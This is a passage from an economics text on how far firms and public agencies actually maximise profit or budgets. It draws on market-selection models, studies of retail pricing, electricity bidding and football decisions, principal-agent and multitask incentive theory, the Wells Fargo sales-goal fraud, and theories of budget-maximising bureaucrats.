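Selection can also change the conditions that made a firm successful. Blume and Easley note that in Nelson and Winter's model, where maximisers took over, prices were fixed and all firms had access to the same technology. Suppose instead that some dyeworks use less indigo and others use less labour. While indigo is expensive, those that use less of it earn more and grow. As they take over the trade, demand for indigo falls, indigo becomes cheap, and the dyeworks that save on labour may become more profitable. Blume and Easley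 had earlier proved that if an economy of this sort settles, only profit-maximisers remain, but that it may never settle. Until it does, inefficient firms can even drive out efficient ones.

Luck also makes it harder for competition to favour skilled firms. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* summarises a model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens in which a firm's results depend on skill plus a random element that is occasionally very large and carries over from year to year. The longer the process runs, the more likely the top performers are to owe their results to luck, and selection can work against the most skilled firms.

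### Maximisers that go bankrupt

An owner who pursues only profit, and does so skilfully and consistently, may still go out of business. Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner reached this conclusion in a 1999 analysis that Blume and Easley summarise. In their model, owners decide each year how much of the profit to take out as dividends and leave the rest in the firm. Maximising profit means maximising the expected value of all future dividends, with later dividends counted for less than earlier ones. An owner who does this never leaves more than a certain amount in the firm, because beyond that point she values dividends more than extra protection for the business. But a firm with limited reserves will eventually meet a run of losses long enough to bankrupt it.

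The dye works can show how large the effect is. Suppose it gains £1,000 in a good year and loses £1,000 in a bad one, has a 60% chance of a good year, and closes when its reserves run out. If the owner values £1 next year at 95p today, she does best by keeping £3,000 in the works and taking out everything above that. Starting with full reserves, her works will last about 21 years on average and is certain to close eventually. A neighbour who starts with the same £3,000 and never takes any money out has a 70% chance of never closing. After a century or two, nearly all the surviving works founded in that generation would belong to people like the neighbour, even though never taking money out is a very bad policy for an investor.

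This result concerns which firms last, so it doesn't settle what most firms are like at any one time. Profit-maximising owners can keep founding new firms as the old ones fail, so an industry could consist mainly of maximisers even if none of them is old. But the result does undermine treating long-lived companies as the best examples of profit maximisation, because a century-old company with large cash reserves may have survived by paying its owners less than it could have.

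### Profitable without being efficient

A firm's survival depends on its profit, which depends on the prices it can charge as well as on how efficiently it produces. Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Chad Syverson separated these two influences in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* (2008). They used American census records that showed both physical output and revenue for factories making simple products, such as ready-mixed concrete and white bread. More profitable factories were more likely to survive, and profitability depended heavily on demand. New factories tended to charge less than old ones, so the usual revenue-based measures understated their efficiency.

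A wasteful factory with loyal customers can therefore outlast an efficient one that nobody has heard of. Before relying on competition to drive out dirty or badly run firms, it is worth checking whether they have customers who can't buy elsewhere.

Selection also goes on inside firms, as departments and product lines compete for budgets. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, who is interested in companies where AI agents work alongside staff, uses an equation from evolutionary biology to put both levels together. It is named after the population geneticist George Price. In its simplest form it is:

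*w̄* Δ*π̄* = Cov(*w*, *π*) across firms + average Cov(*w*, *π*) within firms

Here *π* is a unit's profitability and *w* is its growth factor, so *w* is 1.05 for a unit that grows by 5%. The bars mark averages across the industry. Cov, the covariance, is positive when more profitable units tend to grow faster and negative when they tend to grow more slowly.

Suppose each of the two dye works has a workshop for plain cloth and one for fancy cloth, all four of equal size. In both works, the head of the fancy-cloth workshop has more friends on the board.

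| | Profit on capital | Growth in the year |
|---|---|---|
| Better works, plain cloth | 12% | 5% |
| Better works, fancy cloth | 8% | 15% |
| Worse works, plain cloth | 8% | 1% |
| Worse works, fancy cloth | 4% | 11% |

The better works earns and grows by 10% overall, and the worse one by 6%, as before. With profitability in percentage points, competition between the works contributes +0.04 to the right-hand side of the equation, while budget politics inside them contributes −0.10. Average profitability in the trade falls slightly, from 8% to about 7.9%, even though the more profitable firm is growing faster. Harré's equation is only bookkeeping and doesn't explain why a board would favour fancy cloth, but it shows that changes within firms can cancel the effect of competition between them.

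### Where selection is weak

Enke limited his argument to firms in active competition and excluded isolated monopolies, which can survive without maximising profit. If the dye works is the only one in the valley, for example, any price between £4 and £12 covers the cost of the dyeing. At either £5 or £11 it makes £70 a day, less than half of what it could make. If £70 covers the rent and the bank payments, nothing forces the owner to do better.

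Subsidy has a similar effect. Friedman himself accepted that a business that repeatedly fails to maximise profit can survive if it receives resources from outside. These may come from a government, a parent company or a wealthy family. Owners can also keep such a business going without adding money, by accepting a return of, say, 3% when they could earn 6% elsewhere.

In principle, other investors could stop this by refusing to lend to the firm or by buying it and running it better. Blume and Easley accept this argument for an ideal capital market, in which investors judge firms correctly and can insure against every risk. Badly run firms would never raise money in such a market. But investors who judge wrongly may finance a badly run firm until their own money runs out, which can take a long time. In markets where people cannot insure against every risk, over-optimistic investors may push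 asset prices so high that sensible investors decide to spend more now and save less. This decision is in the sensible investors' own best interests, but their share of the wealth can shrink to nothing over time.

Size can protect a firm too. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* describes a theory by William Barnett in which institutional advantages help large organisations survive even when they compete badly. Small organisations lack this protection, so those that survive tend to be tougher competitors. Barnett predicted and found that the large survivors put less competitive pressure on their rivals.

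### One price for every supermarket

Since competition leaves so much room for error, economists have tried to measure how far firms fall short by comparing their actual choices with the most profitable ones. Defenders of the maximising firm usually reply that the researchers overlooked a cost and that the firm was optimising after all. They may be right, since firms often know things about their business that researchers don't. But anyone can explain any behaviour by assuming a large enough cost, so the reply is informative only if someone can measure the cost independently or use it to make a further prediction.

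Some of the best evidence comes from *Uniform Pricing in US Retail Chains* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2017), which used scanner records from 2006 to 2014 for 1,365 products in 9,415 food stores belonging to 64 chains. Within the average chain, customers' income per head ranged from about $23,100 at the 10th-percentile store to $41,600 at the 90th. Some stores had almost no competitors within ten kilometres and others had about nine. Yet each chain charged nearly the same prices in all its stores. Prices rose by about 4.2% for every extra $10,000 of customer income when comparing chains, but by only about 0.5% when comparing stores within a chain.

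The benchmark uses the price elasticity of demand (η), which is the percentage change in sales when the price rises by 1%. If η is the same at every price, the most profitable price is the cost of one more unit multiplied by η / (1 + η). In stores with the least price-sensitive customers, η was about −2.22, so the best price was 1.82 times cost. In stores with the most price-sensitive customers, η was about −2.81, so the best price was 1.55 times cost. To maximise profit, the first group should have charged 17% more than the second, but the actual difference was 0.4%.

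In the 2019 revision of their paper, DellaVigna and Gentzkow estimated that the median chain could have made another $16.1 million a year, or 1.6% of its revenue, by adapting its prices to each store. An earlier version had put the loss at 7 to 9% of profits, according to NBER's *The Effects of Uniform Pricing by US Retail Chains* (2018). DellaVigna and Gentzkow also found that when 114 stores passed from one chain to another, their prices switched sharply from the old chain's to the new chain's. The stores' locations hadn't changed, so this is hard to explain if prices reflect local customers.

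Chains may avoid charging different prices in different stores because a shopper who finds the same soup cheaper across town could get angry and stop trusting the chain. But prices were also nearly uniform across stores in widely separated markets, where few shoppers could compare them, which weakens this explanation unless chains worry about news coverage or prices posted online. The work of setting thousands of local prices may also deter chains. A pricing department with a budget of $5 million a year would earn back three times its budget if it captured the whole gain, but it would probably capture less, because it would sometimes misjudge how customers in each store will respond.

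DellaVigna and Gentzkow asked managers and consultants why chains don't vary their prices locally. They mostly mentioned brand image or managerial inertia, and the researchers suspect that inertia matters more. If chains start to vary their prices as soon as suitable software becomes cheap, the work of setting local prices was probably the obstacle, but if they don't, inertia is the better explanation.

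The shortfall affects shoppers as well as shareholders. DellaVigna and Gentzkow calculate that uniform pricing raises prices in the poorest tenth of American postcode areas by about 10% relative to the richest tenth. A chain that was better at maximising profit would have charged poor shoppers less. Uniform pricing also weakens the link between local conditions and local prices. During the recession of 2007 to 2011, food prices in a county depended partly on changes in house prices in distant regions where the same chains had stores. A city that tries to influence a national chain through local costs may therefore see little change in the chain's local prices.

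### Small power companies and large ones

In the Texas electricity market, researchers could see both what firms bid and what it cost them to generate power. Most electricity there is sold under private contracts, but the grid operator also runs an auction to cover last-minute differences between supply and demand. *Understanding strategic bidding in multi-unit auctions* (Hortaçsu and Puller, 2008) studied a period when this auction handled 2 to 5% of the energy. Each company submitted a schedule of how much more or less power it would supply at each price. The operator added up the schedules, found the price at which supply met demand, and paid that price to everyone who sold.

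The most profitable schedule depends on a company's generating costs, how much power it has already promised to deliver and what its rivals are likely to bid. Hortaçsu and Puller calculated it for weekday evenings between September 2001 and January 2003, leaving out periods when the transmission lines were congested. The companies with the most at stake submitted schedules close to the most profitable one. Smaller companies submitted schedules so steep that they offered little extra power even at attractive prices. If a plant can generate a megawatt-hour for $30 and the market pays $45, a company that offers 5 megawatt-hours when it could have sold 50 gives up $675 in an hour.

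Over the market's first year and a half, the municipal utility in Garland made 13% of the extra profit it could have earned by bidding well rather than staying out of the auction. Central Power and Light made 8%, and Tenaska Frontier Partners 5%. In a separate analysis of the same market, Sioshansi and Oren also found that all but the largest generators made offers far from optimal.

The case for hidden costs is stronger here than in the supermarkets. In an earlier version of their paper, *Understanding Strategic Bidding in Restructured Electricity Markets*, Hortaçsu and Puller found that neither the cost of adjusting the machinery, nor limits on transmission, nor collusion could account for the steep bids. But a company also needs traders, software and market data to bid well, and these cost about the same for a small company as for a large one. The traders they interviewed confirmed this.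 A small company might therefore spend more on bidding well than it would gain.

On this reading, the companies took more care when more was at stake, as profit-seeking organisations would. Yet Central Power and Light owned 7% of the state's generating capacity, more than some companies that economists would call large, so size cannot be the whole explanation.

In *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?*, Hortaçsu, Luco and colleagues (2019) studied the Texas market again, using a model in which companies differ in how far they think through their rivals' reasoning. The evidence on whether companies learned is mixed. Hortaçsu and Puller had estimated that small firms' performance improved by about 10% a year, but offers of very small quantities were as common in the market's second year as in its first.

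Letting several small companies share a trading desk could show whether high costs or low ability holds them back. If cost was the obstacle, they should be keen to share a desk, and their bids should improve quickly. If they turn down a desk that would clearly pay for itself, or keep submitting steep bids once they have it, the problem must be how they are run.

Better bidding would not have helped customers in every way. The large companies came close to maximising profit partly by using their market power, holding back output to keep the price up. This wasted some generating capacity, but Hortaçsu and Puller were surprised to find that the small companies' clumsy bids wasted more.

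### Football coaches and their jobs

A professional American football team has a clear objective, frequent feedback and many chances to repeat a decision. It gets four attempts to move the ball ten yards. On the fourth it usually kicks, either to score three points or to make the opponents start further back. It can instead try to gain the remaining yards, but if it fails, the opponents take over where the ball is.

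In *Do Firms Maximize?* (2006), David Romer tested whether National Football League teams choose correctly between kicking and playing on, using play-by-play records from the first quarters of games in the 1998, 1999 and 2000 seasons. He estimated how many points having the ball is worth at each position on the field, and used these estimates to calculate which choice was better. When playing on was better, teams kicked about nine times out of ten. With better decisions, a typical team would have won about one more game every three seasons.

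The most plausible hidden downside of gambling falls on the coach. Commentators blame him if he gambles and loses, but they blame the players if he orders a kick and loses. He may therefore be choosing very well for himself while the team wins less often than it could. That would still not make the team an optimiser, because the downside falls on an employee rather than the organisation. An owner could test this explanation by promising a coach that he won't lose his job over failed gambles. If the coach still kicks, he probably believes that kicking wins games.

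Teams have since followed Romer's advice to some extent, and they now go for it on fourth down much more often than they did in 2000. If kicking had been the best choice all things considered, the spread of statistical analysis should have made little difference. But the change took well over a decade, even though every team could read the paper and check the results. Market selection did little to speed it up, since a team that loses games doesn't go out of business.

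### An experiment in Indian weaving mills

All these comparisons depend on the researchers' calculation of what would have been best. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues avoided this problem in *Does Management Matter?* (2013) by changing how firms worked and watching what happened. They studied large textile firms near Mumbai, many of which kept poor records of defects and had piles of unsorted yarn. A consulting company examined all the plants, then spent several months helping a randomly chosen group adopt standard practices, such as recording every defect, maintaining the looms on a schedule and tracking stocks. The firms paid nothing for this.

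Productivity in the plants that received help rose by 17% in the first year, compared with plants that were only examined. Within three years, the firms whose plants received help had also opened more plants.

The firms later introduced the same practices in their other plants without the consultants. This counts against the argument that the mills had been right not to pay for the consultants' time, which was free to the owners but would have been expensive to buy. Bloom and colleagues concluded that the main obstacle had been a lack of information. Some owners had never heard of the practices, and others did not believe they would be profitable. These firms had survived competition because import tariffs protected the industry and well-run firms found it hard to expand. Owners were reluctant to trust managers from outside the family, so the size of a business depended partly on how many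 male relatives could help to run it.

When the researchers returned about nine years after the experiment, the plants had dropped roughly half of the new practices, though they were still clearly better managed than the others. Some practices may have taken more effort to keep up than the first year's results suggested, and some may have lapsed because the managers who understood them had left. To tell which, researchers would have to check whether plants had profited from dropping a practice, or whether new managers who learned of it would bring it back.

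## How targets and pay turn a stated goal into daily work

An owner who wants profit depends on people who mind the vats, answer letters and take orders, and most of them never see the accounts. Suppose the dye works has grown to 200 employees, and its directors want it to earn a good profit for decades. They break this goal into sub-goals and tell the sales office to build a loyal set of customers. The sales manager can't count loyalty, so he counts orders and pays each salesman £1 for every order. Within a month, a salesman asks a tailor who wants thirty bolts to split the purchase into three orders of ten.

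Each step leaves out part of the original goal. The sub-goal leaves out the sales office's effect on the dye-house, which has to clean a vat every time a salesman promises a new colour. The count of orders leaves out whether customers come back. The salesman earns the same £1 for an order of one bolt as for an order of fifty. He then pursues the pound in ways the manager never thought of. Sociologists call this goal displacement. People come to pursue a rule or a measure for its own sake and lose sight of its purpose. Robert Merton described it in 1940 among officials who kept to the rules so strictly that they could no longer help the public.

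Information also becomes less reliable on its way up an organisation. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) recalled his first job at Ahlstrom, a Finnish conglomerate with 20 to 30 factories. The company had built a literal optimiser, a computer model with thousands of variables, to find the best investment plan. Holmström had to collect the data. The factories' staff wanted to know which numbers would get their plants the money they wanted, and after some months he advised the company to give up the project.

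### Good enough, one goal at a time

Herbert Simon doubted that people in organisations could find the best option, even with honest figures. In the 1950s he argued that they have too little time and knowledge to compare every option, so they satisfice, choosing one that is good enough. Their aspiration level, the least they will accept, tends to rise when good options are easy to find and to fall when they are scarce.

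The price a satisficer settles on can depend on the order in which she searches. The owner who was content with £150 a day began with low prices and stopped at £7. If she had begun at £10 and come down a pound at a time, she would have stopped at £9, which brings in the same profit but charges customers £2 more for every bolt. Counting the trouble of looking further doesn't make her a maximiser because, as Simon argued, she doesn't know what further search is likely to find, so she can't work out the best moment to stop.

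Richard Cyert and James March, who had worked with Simon, extended the idea to whole companies in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). They described a company as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers and customers who want different things. These groups bargain their way to separate targets for output, stock levels, sales, market share and profit, which nobody combines into one objective. The company handles the conflicts by pursuing one target at a time. When customers complain about late deliveries, the sales office gets the small batches it wants, and when costs overrun, the dye-house gets its long runs of a single colour. Because the departments take turns, they may never notice that these decisions contradict each other, whereas a board that compared all the options at once might get stuck in a voting cycle.

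On this theory, a company looks for new options mainly when it misses a target, starting with those close to the symptom and to what it already does. In good years it also builds up slack, such as spare staff and generous terms, which it can cut in bad years, whereas a profit-maximiser would have no slack to cut.

Cyert and March tested part of their account by writing a department store buyer's pricing rules as a computer program. For ordinary stock, the program divided the cost by 0.6 and rounded to the nearest price ending in 95 cents. It predicted about 95% of nearly 200 sampled prices to the penny. That is impressive, but a single department is weak evidence about firms in general.

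If the theory is right, the town should expect less from its charge for dumping dye. An optimiser would install the £30 filter as soon as the charge exceeded £30. But suppose the works makes £160 a day before the charge and the board's profit target is £100. With a charge of £50, the works still makes £110 and meets its target, so nobody looks into filters. The charge has to pass £60 before anyone does. The town might do better to persuade the board to adopt a target for the river, since missing it would prompt a search however high profits were.

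### Solutions that look for problems

In Cyert and March's theory, people start with a problem and then search for a solution. *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (1972), by Michael Cohen, March and Johan Olsen, describes organisations in which people often start with a solution and then look for a problem it could solve. Their example was universities, where goals are vague, nobody is sure which methods work, and people drift in and out of meetings. Each decision is like a bin into which people throw whatever problems and solutions they have.

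Suppose a clerk at a dye works has wanted a telephone for years. He proposes one when orders are late, again after a fire, and again when a customer complains about the colour of a coat. If the board agrees the third time, the minutes will record that it bought the telephone to improve its colours, even though the clerk wanted one long before the complaint.

Cohen, March and Olsen simulated an organisation with ten decisions, ten participants and twenty problems. Under most conditions, the participants usually made a decision before any problem was attached to it, or after the problems had moved to another decision. Jonathan Bendor, Terry Moe and Kenneth Shotts objected in *Recycling the Garbage Can* (2001) that the program fits the verbal theory badly, because its participants move together from one decision to the next.

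The two theories probably suit different decisions. A buyer who prices hundreds of items a month needs a rule, while a reorganisation is rare and attracts people who already have proposals they want adopted. An investigator could find out which kind of decision the telephone was by checking whether the proposal was older than the problem, and whether the clerk dropped it once the reds improved. Someone who wants to redirect a garbage-can organisation should have a plan ready and attend many meetings.

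### Paying for one task out of two

Neither theory explains why the salesman splits his orders. He wants the money, and he knows things about his customers that the manager doesn't. Economists call this the principal-agent problem. The principal, here the manager, can't see how hard the agent, here the salesman, works. She sees only a result that also depends on luck. A fixed wage gives the agent no financial reason to work harder. Pay that depends entirely on results gives him one, but it also makes his income depend on things like the weather, so he will want higher average pay to accept the risk.

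Holmström gives the best compromise for a simple case with one task. If the agent receives a fixed wage plus a share *a* of the result, the best share is:

*a* = 1 / (1 + *r*σ²*c*″)

Here *r* is the agent's dislike of risk, σ² is the variance that luck adds to the result, and *c*″ measures how quickly extra effort becomes more tiresome. If *r*σ²*c*″ equals 1, the agent should get half of the result. If σ² then triples, he should get a quarter.

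The formula implies strong incentives wherever managers can measure results well, yet most employees receive fixed pay. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explained this with a model in which the agent has more than one task.

Take a dyer who spends *e*₁ hours a day at the vat and *e*₂ hours fixing the colour so that it won't wash out. The foreman can work out *e*₁ from the number of bolts, but nobody can check the fixing until a customer washes the cloth months later. The dyer gets a wage *w* plus *a* pounds for each hour at the vat. An hour is equally tiring at either task, so the cost of her effort, *C*, depends only on the total. She chooses her hours to maximise:

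*w* + *a*·*e*₁ − *C*(*e*₁ + *e*₂)

If she moves an hour from fixing to the vat, her total hours stay the same, and so does *C*, but her pay rises by *a*. This is true of every hour of fixing, so she does none, however small the bonus. She adds hours at the vat until the effort of one more hour would offset the bonus for it, where *C*′(*e*₁) = *a*. Without a bonus, she gains nothing by favouring either task, so she is willing to divide her time as the foreman asks.

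Suppose she is happy to work six hours a day, and that *C*(*e*) = (*e* − 6)² pounds. The day's cloth is worth 8√(*e*₁*e*₂) pounds, so cloth with no fixing is worthless.

| Bonus | Hours at the vat | Hours fixing | Value of cloth | Cost of effort | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | £24 | £0 | £24 |
| £4 an hour at the vat | 8 | 0 | £0 | £4 | −£4 |
| £4 an hour on both tasks | 4 | 4 | £32 | £4 | £28 |

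The net gain is for the works and the dyer together, so her pay cancels out. A bonus for the vat alone makes her work two hours longer and ruins the cloth. Paying for both tasks would be best, but the works can't do that without a way to measure fixing. Flat pay is the best of the schemes it can use, giving a net gain of £24 out of a possible £28.

Flat pay works well here because fixing is essential, fixing and vat work compete for the same hours, and the dyer works six hours without a bonus. The result depends heavily on that last assumption, which Holmström and Milgrom state openly. If she did nothing without a bonus, a flat wage would produce no cloth either, and the works would have to find at least a rough measure of fixing.

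In many jobs the tasks compete less completely, and a moderate bonus makes sense. If the foreman can measure work at the vat perfectly and fixing not at all, and the dyer still does some of both, the best bonus is:

*a* = *B*₁ − *B*₂(*C*₁₂ / *C*₂₂)

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are what one more hour of each task is worth to the works. The fraction, which comes from the dyer's cost of effort, is how much fixing she gives up for each extra hour at the vat. Suppose an hour at the vat is worth £6, an hour of fixing £4, and the fraction is one half. The bonus should then be £4. If an hour of fixing were worth £12, there should be no bonus, even though the foreman can measure her work at the vat perfectly.

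The dye works could also divide the work between jobs. Holmström and Milgrom found that an employer should put the tasks that are easy to measure into one job and the rest into another. One dyer would then work at the vat for a bonus while a colleague fixed the colours for a flat wage.

Holmström and Milgrom point to contracts that fit their theory. McDonald's and Burger King franchisees paid royalties of at most 10% of sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive pay. A franchisee owns the long-term value of her restaurant, so she is less likely to neglect it to raise this month's sales. Similarly, makers of electronic components tended to employ their own salespeople where it was hard to measure what each one sold. Other theories could also explain these patterns. For example, a franchisee may insist on keeping what the business earns because she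 has put her own money into it.

Some activities raise the measure but are worthless, like splitting one order into three. Holmström calls this manipulation. A person may dislike cheating enough to resist a small bonus but not a large one. In Atlanta, where schools were under pressure to raise test scores, investigators found cheating on the 2009 tests in 44 of 56 schools. When a bonus depends on reaching a monthly target, a salesman who has already reached it, or has no hope of reaching it, can hold back orders to get a head start on the next month. Paying the same rate for every sale removes the reason to hold back orders, but it doesn't stop him from splitting them.

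### Wells Fargo's sales goals

In the US Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2020), Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, admitted to a fraud that shows every step from stated goal to behaviour. Prosecutors agreed not to bring criminal charges if the bank kept to the agreement's terms for three years. The bank had told investors that it aimed to meet all its customers' financial needs. Its sub-goal was cross-selling, or selling more products to existing customers, which it measured by the number of products per household. The Community Bank, the division that ran the branches, turned this into sales plans with targets that rose nearly every year until 2013. Managers judged everyone from tellers to regional heads partly by the number of products they sold.

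The bank's main federal regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), gives more detail in its *Notice of Charges for Orders of Prohibition* (2020), which sets out allegations against five former executives. The OCC alleged that the bank wanted to sell every customer at least eight products. When a manager proposed a 4% sales increase in 2002, Carrie Tolstedt, who later ran the Community Bank, told him the minimum was 10%. Managers could follow each employee's sales in real time, and from 2011 to the autumn of 2016 the bank dismissed about 8,520 people for poor sales.

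Between 2002 and 2016, employees opened millions of accounts and other products that were fraudulent or unauthorised. They forged signatures and ordered debit cards that customers had not requested. Some waited until the next reporting period to open accounts that customers did want, as Holmström's theory would lead us to expect. The Community Bank generally based each year's goals on the previous year's sales, including fake ones, so cheating in one year made it harder to meet the goals honestly in the next.

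The bank had plenty of warning. In 2002 it dismissed a group of employees at a branch in Fort Collins, Colorado, for faking sales. In 2004 an internal investigator called the problem a "growing plague", and according to the OCC, an internal report that year recommended that the bank stop threatening to dismiss people who missed their goals. By 2012 regional executives were regularly telling the head of the Community Bank that the goals were too high, but she refused to change the sales model fundamentally. The bank dropped the goals only in October 2016, a month after settlements with regulators made the scale of the fraud public.

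Wells Fargo paid $185 million in penalties in 2016 and $3 billion in 2020, and its market value fell by about $7.8 billion after the 2016 settlements. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, capped the bank's total assets in 2018, lifted the cap in June 2025 (Federal Reserve, 2025) and ended the rest of its enforcement action in March 2026 (Federal Reserve, 2026). American Banker's *OCC fines three former Wells Fargo executives a combined $18.5 million* (2025) also reports that Tolstedt paid a $17 million fine and that the bank took back $67 million of her pay. In its decisions on the other three executives, the OCC concluded that thousands of employees had engaged in misconduct under pressure to meet unreasonable goals.

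### A proxy or the profit

By the test of blocked means, Wells Fargo was optimising hard for a proxy, the sales count, because its employees found ways around the bank's checks on sales. When the bank gave credit only for accounts with money in them, employees moved customers' money into the new accounts. When it counted bill-payment accounts only after a payment, they encouraged customers to make token payments. Some altered phone numbers so that the bank's satisfaction surveys wouldn't reach the customers they had cheated.

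Executives also protected the products-per-household figure. In 2013 the bank added a new product to the measure without telling investors. The figure rose by 0.11 that year. The new product accounted for 0.04 of the rise, and the rest came from products that customers had not used for at least a year.

Few of the people involved were optimisers, though. A teller who opened two fake accounts to reach her quota had no reason to open a third. She was satisficing, and her managers kept raising the quota. Thousands of satisficers with rising targets can produce the same figures as a single maximiser.

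One reason to think the bank was failing to optimise for profit is that the fake accounts earned so little. Holmström cites an estimate of $2.6 million, a tiny fraction of the penalties, and the bank had also paid bonuses for opening the accounts. Better measures were available. In 2012 a senior member of staff suggested ending incentive payments for accounts that never received money and debit cards that nobody used. A bank optimising mainly for profit would surely have tried this.

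The OCC's allegations complicate both cases. The agency argued that the sales model was highly profitable because the pressure also produced more genuine sales than the bank would otherwise have made. The Community Bank brought in roughly 55 to 60% of the company's profits between 2010 and 2016, and the bank admits that until about 2015 the division's leaders regarded bad sales as a cost of doing business. Perhaps they were pursuing profit and accepted fraud as a by-product. The penalties don't rule this out, because Wells Fargo made about $23 billion in profit in 2015, so $3 billion was less than two months' profit for misconduct that lasted 14 years, though the cap on its assets may have cost it more.

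But a bank weighing profits against penalties would have wanted to know how much fraud it had. According to the OCC, about 30,000 employees a month showed signs of moving customers' money into fake accounts, and for a time the bank referred only about three of them a month for investigation, because it wanted to avoid more dismissals. Executives also developed a measure that counted only products in use, but kept it from investors, partly because it would have prompted questions about past sales.

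The principal-agent problem explains this behaviour better than either case does. Some executives' pay depended partly on growth in cross-selling, while shareholders would bear most of the cost of a scandal. Like the football coaches who kicked too often, the executives may have made choices that were good for them but bad for the organisation.

Replacing employees did little to stop the fraud. The OCC put staff turnover at about 35% a year, and the bank dismissed more than 5,300 people for cheating between 2011 and 2016, nearly all of them from the branches. Their replacements faced the same goals and took up the same practices, so the drive for sales did not depend on particular employees. After an investigation, the bank's independent directors concluded in 2017 that the only definitive remedy was to judge staff by other measures and stop using sales goals and bonuses to pressure them.

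## What public agencies pursue and how elected politicians steer them

Wells Fargo's directors could compare the cost of their sales goals with the bank's profit, but the head of a public agency has no profit figure to use. A tax office or a river inspectorate doesn't sell its work, so its accounts can't show whether the work is worth what it costs, and no rival will drive it out of business if it isn't. Any goal it has must come from its officials, the politicians who fund it or the law.

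William Niskanen, an economist who had worked in the US Defense Department, argued in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971) that officials try to maximise their agency's budget. An official may want a higher salary, a good reputation, power or jobs to hand out, and all of these tend to grow with the budget.

### Twice the right amount

Suppose the town near the dye works sets up a river inspectorate. The council values *Q* hundred inspections a year at 10*Q* − *Q*² thousand pounds, and each hundred costs £6,000. The first hundred are worth £9,000, the second £7,000, the third £5,000 and the fourth £3,000, so the council should stop at 200. The net benefit is 4*Q* − *Q*² thousand pounds, which is greatest when 4 − 2*Q* = 0, so *Q* = 2. The 200 inspections are worth £16,000 and cost £12,000, so the town gains £4,000.

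The inspectorate wants the largest budget it can get. It offers the council a single package, a set number of inspections at a set price, and the council accepts any package worth at least its price. The most valuable package is 500 inspections, worth £25,000, but the inspectorate can't deliver it because it would cost £30,000. With *Q* in hundreds of inspections and money in thousands of pounds, the largest package that covers its cost is where value equals cost, 10*Q* − *Q*² = 6*Q*, so *Q* = 4. The council pays £24,000 for 400 inspections, which is exactly what it thinks they are worth. It gains nothing overall because the losses on the third and fourth hundreds cancel the gains on the first two.

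An ordinary monopolist, by contrast, supplies too little. A private company selling inspections one at a time would make the most profit by charging £80 each, and at that price the council would buy only 100.

Niskanen's result also depends on costs. If each inspection cost £40, the inspectorate would stop at 500, because the council would pay less in total for any larger number. The inspectorate would then have £25,000 for work that costs £20,000, and it would have no reason to look for savings.

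### What the council has to get wrong

The inspectorate gets its £24,000 only if the council knows what inspections are worth but not what they cost, and has to accept or reject the whole package. A council that knew the cost would offer £12,000 for 200 inspections. Gary Miller and Terry Moe, in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government* (1983), showed how much the outcome changes if the bureau has to name a price per unit before it learns how much the politicians want. In the example, an inspectorate that wants the largest budget does best to quote the true cost of £60 per inspection, and the council then buys 200.

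Another condition is that the council gets nothing if it refuses the inspectorate's offer. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal pointed out in the late 1970s that a refusal often leaves an earlier budget in force. Suppose the council can fall back on last year's 100 inspections for £6,000, which leave the town £3,000 better off. It will reject any offer that leaves the town worse off than that, so the inspectorate can get at most 300 inspections. If last year's arrangement was 200 inspections for £12,000, the inspectorate can't expand at all.

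These conditions are hard to meet for an agency that returns to the same legislature every year. Politicians can call in auditors, compare neighbouring towns or ask a second agency to do the work. The conditions are most likely to hold for something like a new weapons system, where only one department knows the cost and no earlier version exists for comparison.

### Slack, interesting work and turf

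Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger objected in *Toward a General Theory of Managerial Discretion* (1974) that an official who spends the whole budget on output has nothing left for anything else he wants. They expected him to maximise slack, the part of the budget left after producing the output at the lowest possible cost. In the example, slack is greatest at 200 inspections.

| What the inspectorate maximises | Inspections | Budget | Lowest possible cost | Slack | Gain to the town |
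|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The town's gain | 200 | £12,000 | £12,000 | £0 | £4,000 |
| Its budget (Niskanen) | 400 | £24,000 | £24,000 | £0 | £0 |
| Its slack (Migué and Bélanger) | 200 | £16,000 | £12,000 | £4,000 | £0 |

The town loses £4,000 with either bureau, but the remedies work differently. Cutting the budget to £12,000 would halve the number of inspections in Niskanen's bureau, which is what the town needs. In the bureau whose officials want slack, the cut would end the comfortable offices without reducing inspections, provided the officials give up the slack first. Asking for a price per inspection works less well on these officials, because they would quote £80, as the private monopolist did, and the council would buy too few inspections.

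Patrick Dunleavy, a British political scientist, doubted that senior officials care much about the size of their agency's budget. In *Democracy, Bureaucracy and Public Choice* (1991), he argued that they mostly want interesting policy work in small units close to ministers. He separated an agency's core budget, which pays for its own staff and running costs, from money it passes on to contractors, claimants or other public bodies. A pensions ministry might pay out £10 billion a year and spend £200 million on itself. If pensions grow by 5%, its total budget rises by £500 million, but its senior officials have no more to spend on the ministry itself. Seeking a bigger budget also takes up senior officials' time, while the rewards go mostly to people lower down.

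Dunleavy's theory fits a British reform that Niskanen's doesn't. From 1988 the government moved much of the civil service's routine work into separate executive agencies and left small policy departments at the centre. Officials who wanted to run the largest possible departments should have strongly resisted this. But David Marsh, Martin Smith and David Richards, who interviewed senior officials for *Bureaucrats, Politicians and Reform in Whitehall* (2000), thought Dunleavy had understated ministers' role in the reform. If Margaret Thatcher's government would have pushed it through whatever officials wanted, the reform is weak evidence of their preferences.

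### Do officials chase budgets?

André Blais and Stéphane Dion collected the evidence in *The Budget-Maximizing Bureaucrat* (1991). Officials generally ask for more money, but the evidence that they get more because they ask is weaker, and the evidence that they gain personally is weaker still. Robert Young found little connection between the growth of an agency's budget and its officials' careers, and Ronald Johnson and Gary Libecap found that growth did little to raise the salaries of US federal staff. Niskanen accepted in his chapter that officials probably maximise something closer to slack than to the total budget.

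Even the requests are weak evidence of what officials want. An official may ask for more inspectors because she believes in clean rivers, or because she expects the council to cut every request by a tenth.

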